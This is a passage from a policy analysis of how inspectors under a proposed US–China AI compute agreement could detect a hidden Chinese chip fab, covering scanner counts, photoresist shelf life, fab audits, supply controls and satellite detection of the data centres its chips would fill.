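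Machines are much easier to count than bottles. China has about 350 immersion scanners, and the reference fab would need three, or five if two were kept idle for parts. ASML sold all of them and knows their serial numbers. Visiting every scanner once a year would take at most 350 inspections, compared with the roughly 2,900 a year that the IAEA carried out in 2019 and 2020. If five scanners were missing, inspectors would have strong evidence of a hidden fab within months. The count would be less reliable for machines bought second-hand or made in China.

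An agreement could also limit how much material declared fabs may store, so that they couldn't hold a reserve for a hidden one. But a limit of two or three months' worth would leave declared fabs exposed to supply cuts like those of 2019 and 2026, and chipmakers would probably resist it.

### Reconstructing earlier purchases

ArF resist, undercoats and slurry spoil within three years even in the high estimates, so inspectors would only need sales records from the three years before the agreement took effect to cover any that could still be usable at that point. Compressed gases can last ten years and scanners for decades, so sales records for those would need to go back further.

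A small fab's purchases would barely show in national totals. China's ArF photoresist market was worth 2.6 billion yuan, or about $375 million, in 2024. At $150 to $1,500 a kilogram, that would buy 250 to 2,500 tonnes. A 30-month stock for the reference fab would be about 12.5 tonnes, or 0.5 to 5% of one year's purchases, and a nine-month stock would be 1.5% at most. When South Korean companies rushed to buy resist in 2019, they bought about 8% of a normal year's purchases on top of their usual orders. If declared fabs also stocked up before an agreement, their purchases would easily hide those of a secret fab.

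Inspectors would have to trace individual customers and batches. China's chip industry is increasingly hard to assess from outside, partly because many of its companies are unlisted, according to the policy journal American Affairs. Estimates of chip smuggling suggest how uncertain the results could be. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, even though AI chips cost far more than bottles of resist and attract far more attention.

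Foreign suppliers would have to reveal their customers and prices, which they usually keep secret. They could also lose or discard old records while governments were still negotiating. Governments could promise early, at almost no cost, to make suppliers keep their sales records.

### Auditing declared fabs

An audit of a declared fab compares the materials the fab bought with the materials its wafers should have used. If the fab secretly passed photoresist to a hidden fab, it would have bought more than its own wafers needed. To calculate that need, inspectors require the number of wafers, the number of mask layers and the amount of resist used per coat, all of which reveal something about the fab's recipes. Inspectors could limit what the fab has to disclose by checking only a few materials.

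Exchanging stock is harder to catch, because the hidden fab returns an old bottle for each fresh one it takes. The declared fab's purchases still match its use, so an audit that only compares quantities would find nothing. The gate monitoring that Baker suggests for undeclared chips and machines could catch the swap if inspectors checked materials both entering and leaving, although a few bottles are easy to hide in a lorry.

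If a declared fab were swapping its fresh resist for old bottles from a hidden store, the age of the bottles could reveal the exchange. A fab that normally keeps two months of resist should not be opening bottles that are 18 months old. If one bottle in ten came from the hidden store, a random sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 – 0.9²²). A state could print new labels, but inspectors could test whether the resist needed a different exposure dose from a fresh bottle of the same product. Some resists change so little with age that this test would be inconclusive.

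The audits would also interrupt production. In his cost estimate for nuclear inspections, Baker assumes that an average plant loses two days of output a year to them. For a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, that would be about 3,300 wafers. Checking records and bottles in a storeroom should disrupt a fab much less, since the machines could keep running.

### Watching the inputs that spoil first

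If inspectors cannot monitor every material, they should start with the ones that a hidden fab would have to reorder soonest. These are polishing slurry, ArF resist and undercoats, fluorine mixtures for lasers, and scanner parts. Compressed helium and blank wafers last much longer in storage, so monitoring their sales would reveal a fab that had stockpiled them much later.

Which supplies inspectors should watch depends on what the state can make itself. If it makes its own slurry, watching slurry sales would be pointless, and inspectors would do better to concentrate on ArF resist, undercoats and scanner parts. They should also watch resist ingredients, such as polymers and photoacid generators, because a state could store these dry and mix them later.

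Controlling the supply of resists and undercoats is the cheapest of the four responses, since only a few companies make the best ones. It can't shorten the run of a fab that already has its stock, but it can prevent a second stockpile, for example if suppliers deliver only a month's supply at a time to declared fabs. The undeclared fab would then have to stop when its first stock ran out, and would have little chance of starting again.

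### Could a hidden fab make AI chips at all?

The estimate matters only if a hidden fab is possible. Koopmanschap and Barten think that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably stay true for some years. If so, stockpiled materials are a minor concern, and inspectors should concentrate on finding chips that already exist. A report by the US House Select Committee on competition with China's Communist Party supports part of their view, concluding that China still cannot make frontier AI chips in the numbers, at the yield or with the sophistication it wants. A fab also needs engineers with tacit knowledge that takes years to acquire, as IAPS points out, and a state cannot stockpile them.

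Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, because smaller and simpler fabs would then be enough. They argue that hidden data centres would still be the bigger problem, since a fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centres its chips could fill.

Part of the disagreement is about what a hidden fab would have to achieve. It would not need to match TSMC, because the reference fab's output in the first case would equal about 580,000 H100s, far above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16. A fab with an older process would make weaker chips that need more electricity. But it could use older photoresist because its patterns would be coarser, and China makes a larger share of the materials and machines for older processes.

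A state could also avoid the difficulty of building in secret by converting an existing fab or leaving one off its declaration. Satellite images would show a factory that had stood there for years. This threat seems more realistic than secret construction, and it is the one that counting scanners would address best.

China has also made faster progress than export controls were meant to allow. SemiAnalysis cited a flagship Huawei chip made with SMIC's 7-nanometre process as proof that the American rules were too weak to stop it. China also kept its prototype EUV machine from the public for months, even though it fills nearly an entire factory floor. The machine was complete in early 2025, according to a Reuters report quoted by Chip Briefing, and the public learned of it only that December, although foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A fab with hundreds of machines would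 be far harder to hide than a laboratory with one.

The chips would be harder to hide than the fab, because they need electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. At that rate, chips equal to 580,000 H100s would need about 580 megawatts, so the state would have to divide them among at least 58 small sites, any of which inspectors might find. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one, so splitting up the chips might be only a small disadvantage to the state.

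Assuming each wafer takes 1,500 kilowatt-hours, the fab might draw only about 10 megawatts, so power use alone would not reveal it. Its tank farm, nitrogen plant and regular chemical tanker traffic would be better clues.

### Hidden fabs and hidden chips

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a joint American and Chinese regime that delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote parts of the plan, describes new chips as easy to control, because only a few factories can make them and auditors could work inside each one. It treats old chips as the greater worry. *AI 2040* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of them, leaving 1.5% that a state might hide. It calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

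A hidden fab would add to the 1.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 1.5% is about 300,000. The first case would add the equivalent of 580,000 H100s, or 160,000 to 230,000 if memory were as scarce as in 2025. A fab of this size could therefore increase the hidden stock by half or nearly triple it. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the plan begins in the late 2020s, when the world will have many more chips and 1.5% of them will be a larger number.

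How much this matters also depends on how long the agreement lasts. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, as Scher and colleagues note, so a hidden stock of chips loses value unless the state can replace them. A fab that depends on stored materials can make replacements only in the first two or three years. In an agreement meant to last until 2040, the larger risk would be a state that learned to make its own ArF resist and scanner parts, because its fab would never have to place the orders that inspectors were watching for.
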